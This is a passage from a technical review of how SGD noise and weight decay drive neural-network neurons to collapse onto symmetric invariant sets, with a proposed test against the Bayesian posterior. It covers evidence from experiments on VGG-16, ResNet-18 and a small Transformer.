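After training, some layers contained large clusters of nearly identical neurons. Neurons with similar incoming weights also had similar outgoing weights, as the theory of permutation invariant sets requires. Higher learning rates usually left fewer independent neurons. In VGG-16, the share of independent neurons fell sharply at the eighth convolutional layer, where the number of neurons doubles from 256 to 512. Adding fresh label noise at a fixed learning rate also reduced the number of independent neurons.

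In another experiment, Chen and colleagues tested the teacher-student model's prediction that weak signals keep shrinking after the loss has stopped changing. They trained both networks at a learning rate of 0.1 and lowered it to 0.01 after 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 steps. Training loss and test accuracy had leveled off by 10,000 steps, but networks that spent longer at the high learning rate had fewer independent neurons when the rate dropped and reached higher test accuracy afterwards. This fits the prediction but does not show that losing neurons caused the improvement.

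The batch-size results did not match the theory, in which the noise depends on η/B and smaller batches should therefore have the same effect as a higher learning rate. When Chen and colleagues varied the batch size at a learning rate of 0.02, the number of independent neurons changed in complicated ways that differed from the effect of the learning rate. They suggest this may be because SGD drew examples without replacement and the training procedure randomly altered the images, both of which depart from the theory.

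### Weight decay as an alternative explanation

All of these runs used a weight decay of 0.0005, which can produce the same symmetric networks without any noise. Suppose weight decay adds ½κ|w|² to the loss, and moving a distance r away from an invariant set lowers the average loss by ½cr². The total then changes by ½(κ − c)r². If κ is larger than c, the invariant set contains a minimum instead of a saddle, and gradient descent converges to it. Ziyin proves that, for a loss with a reflection symmetry and curvature bounded from below, enough weight decay puts every minimum in the set of parameters that the reflection leaves unchanged.

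Sometimes any amount of weight decay is enough to determine the solution. In one of Ziyin's examples, the loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², which is zero whenever the two weights add up to one. Weight decay selects the solution with equal weights because it has the smallest norm. SGD noise doesn't affect the difference between the weights, since every training example gives both weights the same gradient.

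Weight decay also acts faster at higher learning rates. Chen and colleagues used a momentum of 0.9, which eventually makes the effect of each gradient ten times as large. At a learning rate of 0.1, weight decay therefore shrinks an unused neuron by about 0.05% per step. It shrinks the difference between two neurons at the same rate if their gradients are otherwise equal. This compounds to a factor of about 150 over 10,000 steps and 500 million over 40,000 steps. A longer period at a high learning rate would bring such neurons much closer to an invariant set even without noise.

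| Change in training | Gradient noise | Weight decay per step | Independent neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate | Stronger | Faster | Usually fewer |
| Later drop in learning rate | Acts for longer | Acts for longer | Fewer |
| More label noise | Stronger | Same | Fewer |
| Smaller batches | Stronger | Same | No simple trend |

Only the last two experiments separate the effect of noise from that of weight decay, and their results conflict. The label-noise result supports an effect of noise, but wrong labels also change the average loss. With the usual cross-entropy loss, giving 20% of the images a random wrong label is equivalent, on average, to lowering the target for the correct class from 1 to 0.8. This weakens the signal that keeps neurons active and distinct, so weight decay can overcome it more easily. Changing the batch size avoids this problem, but the results of that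 experiment did not follow the prediction.

Ziyin compared ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with and without weight decay. With weight decay, neurons in the next-to-last layer formed blocks whose activity was highly correlated. Such blocks were rare without it, so SGD's gradient noise alone produced little merging at ordinary settings. Stronger noise can have an effect by itself, at least in small models. In a matrix factorization problem without weight decay, Ziyin found that high learning rates and strong label noise led to solutions of lower rank. The effect disappeared when residual connections removed the symmetry.

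### Noisy labels in ResNet-18

Ziyin and colleagues tested the Lyapunov exponent as a predictor in networks with 200 inputs, 200 hidden neurons and 200 outputs. The target was a mixture of the input and random noise. A calculation that treated each direction separately closely predicted the learning rates and noise levels at which the second layer lost rank, in both linear and tanh networks. Adam also produced low-rank solutions under similar conditions.

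In a smaller linear network, they also measured the gradient. Its component along a direction the network had lost went to zero, while the full gradient stayed well above zero. This is how SGD should behave near a Type-II saddle.

They then trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100,000 steps at various learning rates, using batches of 32 and no momentum. In some runs they randomly replaced labels at every step, and in others they mislabeled a fixed set of images. They measured the rank of the next-to-last layer's output and the share of weights close to zero in several convolutional layers. The rank changed abruptly at certain combinations of learning rate and noise level, which formed a boundary, and the share of near-zero weights showed a similar pattern. When the labels were very noisy, test accuracy was highest near this boundary.

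Larger batches raised the rank again. This is better evidence that noise lowers the rank than the learning-rate comparisons, because changing the batch size does not change the rate of weight decay. The paper does not report whether these runs used weight decay, but a constant amount could not by itself explain a difference between batch sizes.

Ziyin and colleagues interpret the low-rank networks as having trouble escaping the Type-II saddle near which training begins. They suggest this difficulty may be why Transformers usually need a learning rate that starts low and rises gradually. The result does not show that SGD left a good solution for a worse one. Rank is also an imperfect measure of learning. With strong label noise and a low learning rate, the networks had full rank but classified images no better than chance.

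### Merging neurons in a Transformer

Ramachandran and Sra made the most detailed measurements, tracking individual pairs of neurons in a small Transformer that learned addition modulo 17 from 202 examples. They trained it with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient.

They also derive a condition for two neurons to stay close together under Adam or AdamW. Let x be the displacement from the point where the neurons are identical, and let Σ be the noise covariance in the directions that separate them. Adam multiplies each parameter's gradient by its own factor, and c is the matrix of these factors, averaged over the two neurons. With κ now standing for AdamW's weight decay, the condition is

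−2η x·c∇L − 2ηκ|x|² + E + η² tr(cΣc) ≤ 2(1 − α)η² (x·cΣc x)/|x|².

The first two terms are the effects of the average gradient and weight decay, and each is negative when it pulls the neurons together. E covers momentum, gradient clipping and the difference between the two neurons' factors. The last term on the left is how much noise tends to increase the distance between the neurons, and the right-hand side is the Itô effect, which counteracts that increase. If the condition holds for some α between 0 and 1, the expected value of |x|^(2α) falls, and Doob's inequality limits the chance that the neurons separate before they come very close. The proof assumes that Adam's scaling factors are constant over this period and that the noise in Adam's averaged gradient is independent from step to step.

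For two fixed pairs of neurons, the condition held at 50 to 62% of checkpoints, and at 62 to 66% of checkpoints where the neurons were already close. The variance of the noise was nearly proportional to the squared distance between the neurons, as the theory of stochastic collapse requires.

However, the noise did not cause the merging. The noise terms in the condition were roughly 300 times smaller than the combined pull of the gradient, weight decay and Adam's scaling. Without weight decay, the average gradient would have pushed the neurons apart at 89 to 95% of checkpoints. The noise was weak partly because each batch contained 128 of the 202 training examples.

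The training loss spiked about once every 680 epochs, and the spikes often drove apart neurons that had come close together. In most of the pairs that came close, weight decay was shrinking both neurons toward zero. Among the neurons that remained active, merging reduced the number of distinct ones by 17 to 24%.

Ramachandran and Sra also trained small networks with SGD, again with weight decay. In one test, networks with 32 neurons in a single layer learned a function that one neuron can compute, so merging neurons did not worsen the fit. These networks ended with an average of 2.3 distinct groups of neurons. In a second test, six neurons trained with strong label noise formed about two groups, and the target was then made more complicated, so that merging did worsen the fit. At the original learning rate and noise level, the neurons split further within 2,000 steps in 30% of runs, compared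 with 3% when the target stayed the same. Most of the networks therefore did not quickly recover the distinct neurons they needed, but 2,000 steps are too few to show whether they were stuck or only slow to split.

### ReLU neurons that die in one step

A single large update can also kill a ReLU neuron, without any gradual attraction to an invariant set. Suppose a first-layer neuron computes ReLU(0.5x + 0.2) and every input x lies between −1 and 1. If one update moves the bias to −0.8, then 0.5x − 0.8 is at most −0.3 for every input, and the neuron is permanently dead.

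An unusual batch can cause such an update, but so can full-batch gradient descent if the learning rate is too high. The Lyapunov exponent is irrelevant because the neuron dies in one step, not through a long series of random growth factors. The neuron's weights may not be small, so a count of vanished neurons based on weight size would miss it at first.

Weight decay gradually hides the difference between a dead ReLU neuron and one that noise has drawn to zero. With the learning rate of 0.1, momentum and weight decay that Chen and colleagues used, a dead neuron's weights would shrink to a tenth of their size in about 4,600 steps. Using GELU reduces this problem but does not remove it. GELU's slope at an input of −5 is only about −0.000007, so a neuron pushed that far would recover very slowly.

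### Whether the network needed the neurons

Even if noise removes a neuron, the posterior may also favor the resulting network. In the toy models, the dead neuron was the only one, and the loss could have fallen by 0.25. A large network may have other neurons that do the same job. If removing one leaves the loss unchanged, free energy does not disfavor the smaller network, and usually favors it.

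Free energy can favor removing a neuron even if the loss rises. In the eighth convolutional layer of VGG-16, each neuron has 4,608 outgoing weights. If a neuron's incoming weights are zero, its outgoing weights can have any value without affecting the network, which lowers λ by up to 2,304. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the full reduction lowers the λ log n term of the free energy by about 25,000, or 0.5 per image. To offset this, the neuron would have to lower the average loss by 0.5. Guessing among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3, so hardly any of the layer's 512 neurons would lower the loss that much on their own.

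This figure is an unreliable estimate because the expansion assumes far more examples than parameters, and VGG-16 has over ten million parameters. But it shows why counting lost neurons cannot establish that SGD and the posterior disagree.

Removing symmetric traps is one way to find out whether they matter. In *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization*, Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2024) add a small fixed random offset to every parameter before computing the loss. Together with weight decay, this removes nearly all of the network's reflection symmetries. In their first experiment, they initialized a two-layer ReLU network with some identical neurons. SGD and Adam could not separate these neurons, and the network remained stuck. With the symmetries removed, the number of initially identical neurons no longer affected the final training loss.

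Small offsets made almost no difference to test accuracy in ordinary training of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. This suggests that any neurons lost to symmetry were not important there, although comparing the result with the posterior would require training loss rather than test accuracy.

The traps mattered more when the task kept changing. A convolutional network learned to recognize handwritten digits ten times in a row, with the pixels in a different order each time. Its rank and accuracy fell from task to task, but removing the symmetries kept both high. It also helped a simulated robot walk on surfaces with changing friction. These experiments show that symmetric traps can limit later learning, but they did not vary the gradient noise, so they do not show that noise led the networks into the traps.

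Losing plasticity, the ability to learn new tasks, can be consistent with the posterior, since a posterior based only on the first task does not favor keeping neurons that only a later task needs. SGD departs from the posterior when the data change and it cannot bring those neurons back. Noise can help at that point if it does not vanish in the trap. In a regression problem with a sequence of tasks, Ziyin found that either removing the symmetry or adding noise to the gradient prevented the loss of plasticity.

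### What a direct test would need

None of these studies estimated λ or drew a posterior sample at a collapsed network. They also did not measure how far the loss could fall if a network that collapsed during training regained its lost neurons. Hennick and De Baerdemacker compared SGD with a posterior sample, but they used weak noise and did not look for collapsed neurons.

To isolate the effect of noise, researchers could train networks with a smooth activation function and no weight decay, and vary only the batch size. If they kept weight decay, the posterior would need a matching prior. A penalty of ½κ|w|² in the average loss over n examples corresponds to a Gaussian prior with variance 1/(nκ) for each weight. With κ = 0.0005 and n = 50,000, the prior's standard deviation is 0.2. A posterior with this prior might also favor some of the collapsed networks.

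To measure the loss gap, researchers could next move the lost neurons slightly away from the invariant set and continue training with large batches until the loss stopped falling. The displacement would have to be large enough for the neurons to recover in a reasonable time, and several random displacements would be better than one.

The learning coefficient requires more care, because λ is undefined if the collapsed network is a saddle. One solution is to treat the smaller network as a separate model. Researchers would estimate λ for it with the lost neurons held at zero, and again for the full network after the neurons had recovered. If ΔL is the loss gap and Δλ is the difference between the two estimates, the posterior favors the full network when

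nΔL > Δλ log n,

apart from bounded terms and the effect of multiplicity. With 50,000 examples and a loss gap of 0.01, the left-hand side is 500, so the posterior would reject the smaller network unless restoring the neurons raised λ by more than about 46.

A second check would be to start a posterior sampler at the collapsed network. The sampler would have to add independent noise to every weight, because with only SGD's noise it could stay in the same trap. If SGD stayed at the collapsed network but the sampler left and settled at a lower loss, that would be direct evidence of the disagreement found in the toy models.
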